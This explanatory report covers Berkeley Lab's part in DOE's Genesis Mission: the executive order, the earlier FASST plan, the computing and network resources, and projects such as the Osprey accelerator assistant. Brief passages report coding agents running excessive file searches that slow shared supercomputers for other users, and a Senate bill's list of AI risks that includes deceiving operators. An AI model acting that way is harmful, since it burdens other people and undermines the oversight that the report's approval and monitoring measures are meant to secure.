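# Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission

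## The Genesis Mission and the FASST plan that came before it

The US Department of Energy (DOE) maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and funds much of its research in energy and the physical sciences. A large share of that research takes place in 17 national laboratories, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab). Berkeley Lab sits on a hillside above the University of California's Berkeley campus, and the university manages it for DOE. The lab's research is unclassified.

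The Genesis Mission is a DOE programme to join the laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data into one system that AI can work with. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. In a release the same day, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), DOE said it aimed to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

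The mission builds on instruments and methods that the laboratories were already using. A user facility is a DOE instrument or computing centre that outside researchers can apply to use, such as Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source, which makes intense X-rays for studying materials. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a U.S. Senate bill that never became law, puts the number of these facilities at 34. A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are familiar examples, but a scientific one might learn from molecular structures instead of prose. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps using software or equipment. For example, it might choose an experiment, send it to a robot, read the result and choose the next one. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine or site, updated with measurements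 from the real one so that operators can try a change on the model first.

### What the executive order requires

The order, number 14363, appeared in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It makes the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE and allows him to delegate daily operations to a senior political appointee. Wright chose Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads the mission overall and brings in other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council.

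Most of the practical content is in section 3, on what the order calls the American Science and Security Platform and DOE now calls the Genesis Mission Platform. The Secretary has to set it up and operate it, and it has to provide:

- high-performance computing, meaning the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, for simulation and for training and running large models;
- AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate routine work;
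- other computational tools, such as predictive models and software for optimising designs;
- foundation models for particular scientific fields;
- secure access to data, whether open, federal or proprietary, and to synthetic data that DOE's computers generate;
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI runs or assists.

The final item makes the platform more than a computing service, because a model proposes an experiment, a laboratory carries it out, and the result goes back into the model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the launch calls this process "closed-loop."

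The deadlines run from the day of signing.

| Days | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify computing, storage and networking resources, including those of industry partners |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
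| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories and production sites have robotic equipment that AI could direct |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the President on the platform, its users, its results and its partnerships |

Kratsios had 30 days after receiving the list of challenges to review it and start working with other agencies to expand it. The list had to cover fields including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. It grew to 26 challenges. The think tank IFP, in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, found that DOE had drawn them largely from research already under way at the laboratories. IFP also thought 26 was too many, because the order compares the mission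 to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal.

The August deadline required the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability for at least one challenge, as far as the available money allowed. The order does not set a performance standard for the platform to meet by then. The promise to double productivity comes from DOE's release, and the order contains neither that promise nor a way to measure it.

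It provided no funding either, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. DOE made the first awards, totaling $320 million, in December 2025 and paid for them with money from that year's tax law and the department's other appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

Berkeley Lab has announced that it is taking part in most of this. It provides computing and networking for the American Science Cloud, the part of the platform for open science. The computing comes from NERSC, DOE's supercomputing centre at the Lab, and the networking from ESnet, the research network the Lab runs for DOE. The Lab also leads BASE, an effort within ModCon, the group of laboratories that builds the mission's shared AI models. BASE is setting up core AI capabilities that many of the mission's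 teams need. Berkeley Lab also works on three of the main seed projects, the first AI projects DOE started under the mission: MOAT on particle accelerators, OPAL on automated biology laboratories, and SYNAPS-I, led from the Advanced Light Source, on research with X-rays and neutrons. Since July 2026 it has led 13 further awards.

In late 2026 Berkeley Lab and the Department of Energy use "super intelligence (SI)" on their Genesis pages for the same technology they earlier called AI, because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to change the term. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and that it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* applies the term to any machine-based system that can make predictions,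 recommendations or decisions. AI developers, by contrast, typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

### FASST, 2024

Eighteen months before the order, under President Joe Biden, DOE had announced a plan with many of the same parts. Deputy Secretary David Turk presented Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) at an AI exhibition in Washington on 7 May 2024. Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that the government should pay for this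 because companies will not or cannot invest in some problems, such as those of national security.

Researchers had discussed the idea in workshops for several years by then. More than 1,300 researchers took part in DOE's consultations between 2019 and 2022, according to *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (2024), a set of slides in which Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory made the case for FASST.

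Berkeley Lab contributed mostly at this early stage. The consultations began in 2019 with a series of "AI for Science" town halls. Katherine Yelick, who then headed computing sciences at Berkeley Lab and is now the Lab's director, helped lead them and co-wrote the resulting report with Stevens and others. Another round of workshops in 2022 led to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). Jonathan Carter, Berkeley Lab's associate director for computing sciences, sat on its programme committee. The Senate bill would have required DOE to write its strategic plan for FASST in line with this second report.

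The Lab also had the kind of data FASST needed. Stevens's examples of scientific foundation models included MACE-MP0, which predicts how atoms in a material interact. Its developers trained it on the Materials Project, a database of calculated material properties that Berkeley Lab runs.

DOE followed the announcement with a release on 16 July, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). FASST had four pillars: AI-ready data; computing; safe, secure and trustworthy models; and applications. Stevens's slides gave figures for these pillars. The figures were one scientist's sketch of a programme, not a budget, but they indicate its intended size.

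"AI-ready" data are data that a model can learn from without much further work. The laboratories hold hundreds of petabytes of scientific data, which people or software must first clean, describe and convert. Stevens warned that a delay in this work would hold up everything else. The target was 1,000 trillion tokens, the small units of data that a model reads, in about five years. Stevens estimated that GPT-4 and Llama 3, two leading models of the time, were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

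Stevens wanted AI machines separate from the general-purpose supercomputers, so that training models would not take computing time from scientists running simulations. Capacity would grow from 20 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) in fiscal year 2026 to 1,000 in 2030. Over the same years, DOE would go from three foundation models for particular fields to 12, and from 10 applications to 60. Stevens estimated that all this would take about 2,000 full-time staff.

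The Senate bill that Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced on 10 July 2024 would authorise $12 billion for FASST, at $2.4 billion a year for five years (section 4(h)). FASST never received funding on anything like that scale. Biden's budget request included $455 million, which the policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik described to Axios as a starting point for something that would arguably need tens of billions over five years.

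But an authorisation only permits funding, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations act. The Utility Dive report obscured this distinction by calling the $2.4 billion an annual appropriation.

On 21 November 2024 Manchin reported a rewritten *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) to the full Senate. It kept FASST but dropped the permission to spend $2.4 billion a year and the guarantee of at least $30 million a year for each of eight or more AI research centres at the laboratories. FastDemocracy's record of the *Department of Energy AI Act* ends with the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that same day and shows no vote. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. A separate House bill, which also lapsed, would have allocated $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, according to the summary in *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation.

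Congress therefore authorised none of the $12 billion. FASST "never got beyond the planning stage", according to IFP, and Berkeley Lab had no FASST programme to carry out.

### What Genesis kept, added and left out

Neither the executive order nor DOE's launch release mentions FASST. In the release, DOE presents the mission as building on Trump's earlier order on AI and the 2025 AI Action Plan. Outside observers connect FASST and Genesis. IFP, for example, describes FASST as the Biden administration's AI-for-science effort and Genesis as the Trump administration's.

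The connection seems fair based on the content, and there are also signs of continuity inside DOE. In October 2025, a month before the order, DOE's Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office said on its web page that its mission was to establish a "Scientific Superintelligence" laboratory. It would curate datasets from across the national laboratories and use them to build foundation models and self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and robots perform them.

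The data pillar changed the least of the four. The Senate bill would have had DOE gather, curate and distribute training data from its own research and from outside partners. The order calls for nearly the same work, including standard formats and records of where each dataset came from, but it emphasizes secure access more and distribution less.

Computing also carried over from FASST to Genesis. FASST depended on new machines, which is one reason it needed so much money. Genesis started with an inventory of the computing resources DOE and its industry partners already had, and the order includes commercial-style cloud computing alongside the supercomputers. Genesis could therefore begin without waiting for Congress, though it would not necessarily reach the capacity that Stevens thought the work required.

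FASST's applications pillar became Genesis's list of national challenges. Both programmes include fusion and the electricity grid. The FASST roadmap also mentioned clean energy technologies, and Stevens's slides proposed foundation models for climate science and carbon management. DOE's launch release for Genesis uses the phrase "energy dominance" and puts advanced nuclear power first.

AI agents and robots are more prominent in Genesis than in FASST. The Senate bill mentioned self-driving laboratories only in a list of shared resources, and it did not mention AI agents. The order requires both as part of the platform and sets a separate deadline for the robotic laboratories. Genesis also extends further across the government. In July 2026, GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reported roles for NASA and the defence and health departments, among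 others. The bill had provided for partnerships with other agencies, but as an activity of a DOE programme.

The order requires DOE to report to the President, whereas the bill would have required it to report to Congress each year on progress and spending.

FASST and Genesis both include AI models, but they differ most on the pillar that calls for those models to be safe, secure and trustworthy. The Senate bill called for research on "AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness, and alignment", and defined alignment as safety research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It would also have set up a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks. DOE would have had to classify, among other things, the ability of AI to help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to write malware, to deceive a human operator, and to act on its own in ways that conflict with human intentions.

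Stevens also used "trustworthy" in a scientific sense, meaning that a model should obey the known laws of physics where the task requires it, give reproducible results and be able to explain its reasoning.

The order's safeguards are about security. Section 3(b) requires the platform to meet rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Section 5(c) adds strict controls on outside collaborators' access to data and models, compliance with export controls, and vetting of users. These measures protect the platform from theft and unauthorised use, but they do little about a model that gives a vetted user a wrong answer or an agent that does something its operator did not want. The order has nothing like the bill's alignment research or risk programme, although it gives agents and automated experiments a larger role than the bill did.

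The shift towards security had started before the change of president. The Senate committee's version of November 2024 added "secure" to the heading on safe and trustworthy models, and "restricting" and "securing" to the list of things DOE should do with its data. It also added a section on screening laboratory visitors from countries that US intelligence considers a threat. But the committee kept the alignment research and lengthened the list of AI risks from seven to nine.

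DOE may still be working on whether AI can be trusted, since an executive order is not a research plan and the laboratories can study reliability as part of any project. The day after the launch, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued for one kind of trustworthiness in a *Science* article that McKenzie quotes. They wrote that scientists must use AI to produce verifiable results, with the data, methods, code and outputs open to public scrutiny.

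## Computing, networking and data from Berkeley Lab

Much of what Berkeley Lab contributes to the Genesis Mission Platform was running or under contract before the mission existed. Researchers have used NERSC and ESnet for decades. On 29 May 2025, six months before Trump signed the order, Wright came to the Lab to announce a contract with Dell for NERSC's next supercomputer, Doudna (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The American Science Cloud started in October 2025, a month before the order. The order added deadlines and a push to connect these resources into one system.

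### One scan's route through the platform

When a researcher scans a battery at the Advanced Light Source, X-rays pass through the battery as it turns, and a camera records an image at each angle. One scan can fill tens of gigabytes. The instrument's computer saves the images in a file, along with notes on the sample, the X-ray energy and the angles.

The file then goes to NERSC, which is on the same hillside as the light source. A supercomputer there combines the images into a three-dimensional picture, and a storage system keeps the picture and the raw data. The researcher may also have scanned the battery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with neutrons, which show lithium better than X-rays do. ESnet carries that scan across the country to NERSC. With both scans there, the researcher can train an AI model to find where lithium has built up.

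Scientists could do all of this before the mission, with a good deal of manual work. After that, the American Science Cloud's catalogue is supposed to list the two scans, so that a scientist at another laboratory, or an AI agent working for one, could find them, check the terms of use and send a job to whichever supercomputer had spare capacity. Berkeley Lab runs the X-ray source, the network and the computing centre on this route. Oak Ridge runs the neutron source and leads the cloud project.

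ESnet connects all 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities, as well as universities and research institutions around the world, according to ESnet's *Q&A* (2026) with its executive director, Inder Monga. The 28 are the facilities of DOE's Office of Science, a narrower count than the Senate bill's 34. The current network opened in 2022, and its backbone links carry 400 gigabits to 1 terabit a second. Sending a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) takes about five and a half hours at 400 gigabits a second and about two and a quarter hours at a terabit a second. It would take two and a half years over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

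Those times assume that one transfer has the whole link and that the disks at both ends can keep up, which is often not the case. Still, a 50-gigabyte scan takes only one second at the full speed of a 400-gigabit-per-second link, so the network is unlikely to be the main delay for the battery researcher, who may wait far longer for a turn on the supercomputer.

Delays in analysis matter most while an experiment is still running. R&D World cited fusion experiments and telescopes as examples that need analysis in nearly real time. A fusion machine may fire a pulse lasting a few seconds and be ready for another some minutes later, and operators can change the settings between pulses if they have the results in time. Astronomers who spot a brief flash have to point other telescopes at it before it fades. SYNAPS-I, one of the projects that will use the platform, aims to cut the analysis of X-ray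 and neutron data from months to nearly real time.

### The American Science Cloud

Monga said the laboratories and facilities share a network but have dozens of different login systems and interfaces, which is the problem the cloud addresses. A researcher who wants to use both NERSC and the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory needs an account at each and has to apply for computing time twice. The two centres also use different software to queue jobs, so instructions written for one will not run unchanged at the other. People put up with this, but it can stop an automated workflow.

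The cloud's designers want to solve this with several shared services:

- Under a common identity system, each facility would accept the same login. It would still decide what that user may do there.
- Common interfaces would let one program send a job or request a file at any facility in the same way.
- Orchestration software, partly AI-driven, would decide where and when each job runs and arrange for its data to be there.
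- Storage services would keep track of datasets held at different laboratories and move them when needed.
- Connections to commercial clouds and to AI companies' leading models would add computing and software that DOE does not own.

*The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of March 2026 slides from the DOE Office of Science, gives a more detailed plan. It adds a catalogue of AI models that users can adapt, services for training and running them, and secure areas for sensitive work. It also includes a framework for AI agents with "telemetry & control", which means recording what the agents do and being able to intervene. The cloud builds on the Integrated Research Infrastructure programme, an earlier DOE effort to link the same computing centres.

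Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge leads the cloud project and Monga is the deputy. The slides list 17 initial infrastructure partners, the groups that supply the cloud's computing, data and connections. Berkeley Lab runs two of them, ESnet and NERSC. It shares a third, the High Performance Data Facility, with the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility (Jefferson Lab) in Virginia. It also belongs to a team that represents user facilities at seven laboratories.

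In 2023 DOE chose Jefferson Lab to lead the High Performance Data Facility, with Berkeley Lab as its partner. The facility is meant to store, manage and share scientific data, which supercomputer centres have usually treated as secondary to calculation. By March 2026 the facility's team had refocused the design and a planned early version of the system on the cloud's data services.

Several Berkeley Lab staff help lead the cloud project, and dozens more work on its design and software. Scientists from the Advanced Light Source and the Joint Genome Institute, the Lab's DNA-sequencing centre, supply data and help decide which features to build first. According to ESnet, research projects such as MOAT (accelerators) and OPAL (biology) also influence those choices.

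The designers expect AI agents to be heavy users, but agents are already causing trouble on shared supercomputers. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, reported from the main supercomputing conference that scientists had, on their own, begun running coding agents on these machines before most centres were ready. (Lockwood works for VAST Data, which supplies the storage for Cech, NERSC's new test machine.) The post describes a study in which Zheng and colleagues at Harvard checked five times a second what was running on login computers, and compared agents with people. The agents ran file utilities 49 times as often as people did, searched through whole directory trees 7.9 times as often, and looked for text across every file in a directory 5.9 times as often.

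An agent's file searches do little harm on a laptop, but a supercomputer's file system serves thousands of people, and one user's searches can slow down everyone else's work. Lockwood attributes this behaviour to agents having learned from programmers on laptops and practised on isolated virtual machines, where nothing taught them to share. A common login could make the problem worse by letting an agent with a scientist's credentials run such searches at several centres. The cloud's designers will need to limit what each agent can use, and the agent framework's monitoring could help enforce those limits.

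### Perlmutter, Cech and Doudna

NERSC has more than 11,000 users. Its current flagship supercomputer, Perlmutter, entered service in 2021 and is named after Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel Prize-winning astrophysicist at the Lab. It has reached about 79 petaflop/s, or 79 million billion calculations a second, on the standard benchmark. DOE's timeline of its machines includes a period of extended operation for Perlmutter.

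The Doudna supercomputer is to replace Perlmutter as Berkeley Lab's flagship. It is named after Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley Lab biochemist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on gene editing. Berkeley Lab promises that the machine, built with Dell hardware and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin processors, will deliver more than ten times Perlmutter's performance.

Dell delivered a smaller machine, Cech, ahead of Doudna in January 2026 so that the company and NERSC's staff could rehearse the installation and test Doudna's software. They also planned to use Cech to work out how to make decades of stored data available on Doudna and how to connect outside resources through ESnet. Berkeley Lab said that users would not have immediate access to Cech, and that it would support the Genesis Mission after this testing period.

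Cech has 72 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most ordinary software, and 144 GPUs, which do many calculations at once and supply most of its speed. The Lab gives two very different figures for that speed. Dividing each by 144 gives the speed of one GPU:

| Arithmetic | Whole machine | Each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.76 petaflop/s | 40 teraflop/s |
| 4-bit | 1.44 exaflop/s | 10 petaflop/s |

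A teraflop is a trillion calculations and a petaflop is a thousand times that, so each GPU is 250 times faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit arithmetic. The difference comes from how many bits the computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number can hold about 16 significant digits. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, which in NVIDIA's format stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, so the same few values can cover both large and small quantities.

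Simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic. For example, the stability of a battery material can depend on a tiny difference between two large energies. If the energies are 10,000.02 and 10,000.01, a computer that keeps only four digits will find no difference. Rounding errors can also build up. In a simulation of a billion steps, an error of one part in 10¹⁶ at each step adds up, at worst, to one part in ten million. If the computer kept only seven digits, the accumulated error could be larger than the answer.

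A neural network can work with much less precise numbers. It multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results, and many of the rounding errors cancel out in the sum. The output is often a choice, such as whether a spot in the battery scan is lithium or carbon, and a small error seldom changes which option scores highest. Developers can test whether a model still performs well after they round its weights. Training usually requires more bits per number than running a finished model, so the 1.44 exaflop/s figure better indicates how fast Cech could run models than how fast it could train them.

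Precision also affects how much hardware DOE would need to meet its goals. Stevens's FASST slides proposed 20 exaflops of AI computing in fiscal year 2026, which would take 2,000 GPUs like Cech's in 4-bit arithmetic but 500,000 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Berkeley Lab planned to install Doudna at the end of 2026, and its arrival is unconfirmed as of early December. SiliconANGLE's *AI and supercomputing converge as NERSC prepares its Doudna system* (2025) said the partnership between NERSC and Dell "has produced Doudna", but the article appeared two months before even Cech arrived.

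The November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, provides an indirect clue. Lockwood summed it up as "Top500 didn't change", and a machine with ten times Perlmutter's benchmark speed would have entered near the top. This is weak evidence, because centres choose whether to submit a result and the Lab's "ten times" may refer to scientific programs rather than the benchmark. Another new DOE machine, Lux at Oak Ridge, did enter the list, at number 14, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026).

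### What makes data AI-ready

Faster machines will not help much if the data are poorly organized. To be AI-ready, files need a consistent format and a description of the sample, the units, the instrument's settings and any processing since. If the X-ray energy for the battery scan is only in the researcher's notebook, a model may not be able to compare that scan with another. The record must also include the access rights, because permission to read a dataset does not always include permission to train a commercial model on it.

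The Materials Project shows how much work this can take even with a well-kept collection. It covers more than 200,000 materials, and each entry gives the arrangement of the atoms and properties such as energy in a standard form that a program can download.

Most users need only the end of a calculation, when the atoms have settled into a stable arrangement. Training a model to predict how atoms move also requires the earlier steps, when forces are still pushing the atoms into place. In 2023 Bowen Deng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and the Lab searched the records of more than a million calculations for those steps. They excluded calculations with incompatible settings, because the calculated energy of a material can differ between methods. The resulting dataset contains about 1.6 million arrangements of atoms and the forces on about 49 million individual atoms.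 MACE-MP0, the model in Stevens's slides, was trained on it.

That is far less than the 1,000 trillion tokens Stevens wanted DOE to prepare, but it was enough for a widely used scientific model. The Materials Project was also an easy case, because its data came from computer calculations that used a limited number of methods, and its staff had organised them for public use from the start. Measurements from an X-ray source, by contrast, come from many research teams with different samples and habits, and the files may never have included much of the description.

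Licence terms vary even within the Materials Project. Most of its data can be used for any purpose with credit, including commercially, but the licence for materials that Google DeepMind contributed from its GNoME project forbids commercial use. An agent collecting training data through the cloud would need to check the terms for each record, which is one reason the catalogue has to contain more than file names.

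### How much of the platform works

Berkeley Lab's separate facilities work without the American Science Cloud. Scientists can apply to NERSC for time on Perlmutter, ESnet carries their data, and anyone can open a free Materials Project account.

The cloud was still being built when DOE and ESnet described it in 2026. In March, five months after the project began, experts from across the department were still devising the plan for cybersecurity and for vetting users, according to the DOE Office of Science. Argonne was developing the service for running AI models, and the High Performance Data Facility was still being designed.

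In July, Monga still described the dozens of login systems as a problem and said the cloud "will make" the facilities behave as one system. Monga said the project had already given scientists access to commercial clouds and leading AI models. ESnet does not say how many people use this access or who qualifies.

The order set a target date of 21 August 2026 for demonstrating a first version of the platform. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that DOE held a Genesis Mission summit on 22 July, but whether DOE demonstrated the platform in time, and on which challenge, is unconfirmed. Candidates for the demonstration included the ten projects listed as already under way in the March slides, among them SYNAPS-I and MOAT. Since the order set no standard of performance, DOE could have met the target with as little as one project running an AI model at a single laboratory.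 A more telling demonstration would be a researcher using one login to send a scan from one laboratory to a computer at another and getting an answer back before the experiment ended.

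## The AI projects that Berkeley Lab leads or joins

DOE started the seed projects before it had a shared platform, so the teams began with the instruments and computers they already had. Berkeley Lab leads MOAT and SYNAPS-I, and works on OPAL with three other laboratories.

### MOAT: an assistant for accelerator operators

Jean-Luc Vay of Berkeley Lab leads the Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT), which includes seven DOE laboratories. Its main product so far is Osprey, software that connects a large language model to an accelerator's control system. In a Berkeley Lab video, an operator types "Show me beam position correlations from sector 4 today", and Osprey finds the right data, writes a program to analyse them and returns the result.

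The team first used Osprey at the Advanced Light Source. Magnets there steer electrons around a ring, and the electrons give off X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations at once. The control system has over 230,000 channels, each a reading or a setting, such as a temperature or the current in a magnet. A mistake can lose the beam, which usually stops every experiment for at least half an hour.

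*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) follows one task from request to result. The task involved undulators, which are rows of magnets on either side of the electron beam that make it wiggle and give off X-rays. Changing the gap between the rows changes the X-rays, but it can also change the size of the beam. The user wanted to know whether the beam size at a given gap depends on whether the gap is opening or closing. If it does, operators need to know more than the gap to correct for the effect.

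The user typed a single request for a scan of 30 gap settings in each direction, with a five-second wait and five measurements at each. The assistant then:

1. turned "the last three days" into exact dates;
2. searched a database of about 10,000 important channels for those that set the gaps and measure the beam;
3. fetched three days of gap readings and wrote a program to find the largest and smallest;
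4. wrote a second program to move the magnets and measure the beam;
5. wrote a third program to plot the results, which showed no significant difference between opening and closing.

Preparing the scan took a few minutes. Hellert and colleagues estimate that writing and debugging the programs by hand would typically take several hours, and they put the speed-up at about a hundredfold. The scan itself still took about an hour. If "several hours" means five, the whole job went from six hours to a little over one, or about six times faster. The estimate covers only this task, and the paper does not report timing an expert on the same work.

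The assistant could not move the magnets on its own, because an operator at the Advanced Light Source has to approve every action that would change a setting. Osprey writes a complete plan before it does anything, and a person can read, edit or reject the plan. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, contrast this with agents that decide one step at a time, which can drift from the goal and give people few natural points to step in. Osprey also saves the programs, logs and results of each run so that engineers can trace what happened. Each facility sets its own approval rules, so another one could require fewer approvals.

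Staff at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, a larger X-ray source near Chicago, have since used Osprey on their own accelerator. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes several jobs it did there. In one, the agent used two years of records to count how often each of the ring's beam-position monitors had dropped out, and picked out the worst for repair. In another, it looked for the cause of a 60-hertz wobble in the beam and found one magnet power supply that was much noisier than the others. Engineers plan to inspect that supply, which will test the agent's diagnosis. The paper does not report how long these jobs took.

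Most of Argonne's use of Osprey is read-only. Where the agent can change settings, Osprey checks each change against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. Staff allow such changes only in well-defined measurements, because the accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, and every experiment depends on it. Osprey has no way yet to resolve conflicts between two agents that try to use the same equipment. This has not mattered so far because the agents make so few changes, but it will if facilities let them make more.

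Eight facilities have installed Osprey, according to the Department of Energy, though that number does not show how often operators use it. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory and MOAT partner, says the team's AI systems are still in the early stages of development.

MOAT also works on digital twins of accelerators. Physicists simulate beams by calculating the forces on large numbers of particles, which is slow. A neural network trained on those simulations can estimate the result almost at once. DOE reports that AI has made the predictions of digital twins at SLAC, a MOAT partner in California, more than a million times faster. DOE does not give the accuracy of these predictions. Accuracy matters most when an operator tries settings unlike those the network was trained on.

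In October 2026 MOAT won one of 12 Phase II awards, which the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists as MOAT-Core. The multi-year award brings the project to 16 institutions, according to Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost*. The team plans to install Osprey at more accelerators, connect it to digital twins and use it to help design new machines. Designers have to choose each magnet's type, strength, length and position, and only a few combinations work well. Finding one can take years of simulation, and the team hopes agents can run much of that search.

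### SYNAPS-I: labelling X-ray and neutron images

SYNAPS-I (SYnergistic Neutron and Photon Science – Intelligence) covers seven DOE user facilities at five laboratories. Its lead contact is Alex Hexemer of the Advanced Light Source. The main problem it addresses is that instruments now produce images much faster than people can analyse them. According to Meta (2026), whose AI models the project uses, detectors once took an image every six seconds and now take 100,000 a second.

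Most of that analysis is image segmentation, which means deciding what each pixel shows. In a battery scan, one pixel might show lithium, the next carbon and the next an empty pore. Once every pixel has a label, a program can measure the size of the pores or count the particles. The simplest method sorts pixels by brightness, but it fails when two materials have the same shade of grey or when the X-ray beam flickers. People then have to correct the outlines by hand, often in hundreds of slices of a three-dimensional scan.

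The team also wants to speed up ptychography, a way of making very sharp X-ray images without a lens. The instrument scans the sample in overlapping spots and records how each spot scatters the beam. A computer then works out the image from the patterns. Berkeley Lab (2026) described the speedup as work for the next few years.

For segmentation, SYNAPS-I combines two models that Meta lets anyone download. Segment Anything Model 3 (SAM 3) outlines objects. DINOv3, which was trained on images without human labels, helps identify each structure and locate it in the sample. Meta developed both for ordinary images, and Hexemer says models of that kind work poorly on scientific data. The team therefore fine-tuned them by continuing their training on images from DOE's instruments.

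The team demonstrated this on grapevines. A vine carries water through narrow tubes called xylem vessels, and in a drought some of them fill with air and stop working. Researchers scan a stem repeatedly as it dries and count the vessels that still hold water. SAM also outlines some of the plant's fibres, because they look much like water-filled vessels. The team prefers these extra outlines to missed vessels, because it can use DINO's labels to remove them afterwards.

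Meta reports that experts needed a month to label each scan in such a series, and that the new system returns a labelled three-dimensional image in about 15 minutes. *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* (Argyriou, 2026) gives about 8 minutes for the same kind of work. The two figures may be consistent, because Argyriou's covers only segmentation, while Meta's includes building the three-dimensional image from the raw scan. The system runs on 300 GPUs. If one scan occupies all of them for 15 minutes, it uses 75 GPU-hours, so the speed depends on access to a supercomputer as well as on the models.

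Neither account gives an accuracy figure. This is a serious gap because a system that mislabelled fibres as water-filled vessels would make a vine look healthier than it was. The team could measure the system's errors on TomoBank's public *Grapevine Petiole* dataset, which has 14 Advanced Light Source scans of drying leaf stalks, with labels that experts have checked.

Researchers at the same light source have also tried a simpler approach. In *From Reconstruction to Interpretation*, Elavarthi, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network to divide any scan into six general classes, such as background, pores and bright regions, without any setup by the user. The network does not name the materials. It is meant to give scientists a rough result within minutes, so they can see whether a scan has failed while they still have time on the instrument. They can correct the labels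 later if they need more detail.

Elavarthi and colleagues labelled 25 image slices by hand, five from each of five scans. They trained the network on four slices from each scan and tested it on the fifth. Each test slice shows the same sample as four of the training slices, so the test was easier than one on a new material. They also tried the network on new scans and judged the results by eye.

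### OPAL: from genes to automated biology laboratories

OPAL, the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories, is meant to help biologists engineer microbes that make fuels and chemicals or recover critical minerals. Berkeley Lab's partners on the project are the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest national laboratories.

A biologist who wants a microbe to make more of a jet-fuel ingredient must know which genes to change. Sequencing machines can read its genes quickly, but biologists do not know what many of those genes do. OPAL's Berkeley Lab members are working on foundation models that link genes to their functions, and on software to connect the models to laboratory robots. A model would suggest a change to a gene, robots would build and grow the altered microbe, and instruments would measure how much of the ingredient it made. Researchers could use the result to check the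 model's prediction and train the model further. Later, AI agents would manage the whole series of experiments.

When the Genesis Mission began, Berkeley Lab predicted that OPAL, then just starting, would let scientists quickly perform experiments that would otherwise take weeks, months or even years. Paul Adams, OPAL's lead contact, said the team needed significantly more data to reach its goals. Robots could help supply that data, but microbes take time to grow, and better software will not speed up their growth.

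### ModCon and the BASE tools

The seed projects share some needs, such as preparing data and testing models. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) exists partly so that each team doesn't have to do this work alone. Argonne leads the consortium, and Stefan Wild, who directs applied mathematics research at Berkeley Lab, leads BASE, one of its four core teams. The other three handle data standards, intellectual property and partnerships, and good practice in scientific workflows.

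BASE stands for Baseline AI R&D Capabilities. In July, Berkeley Lab (2026) described two of the tools it was developing for the teams working on the national challenges.

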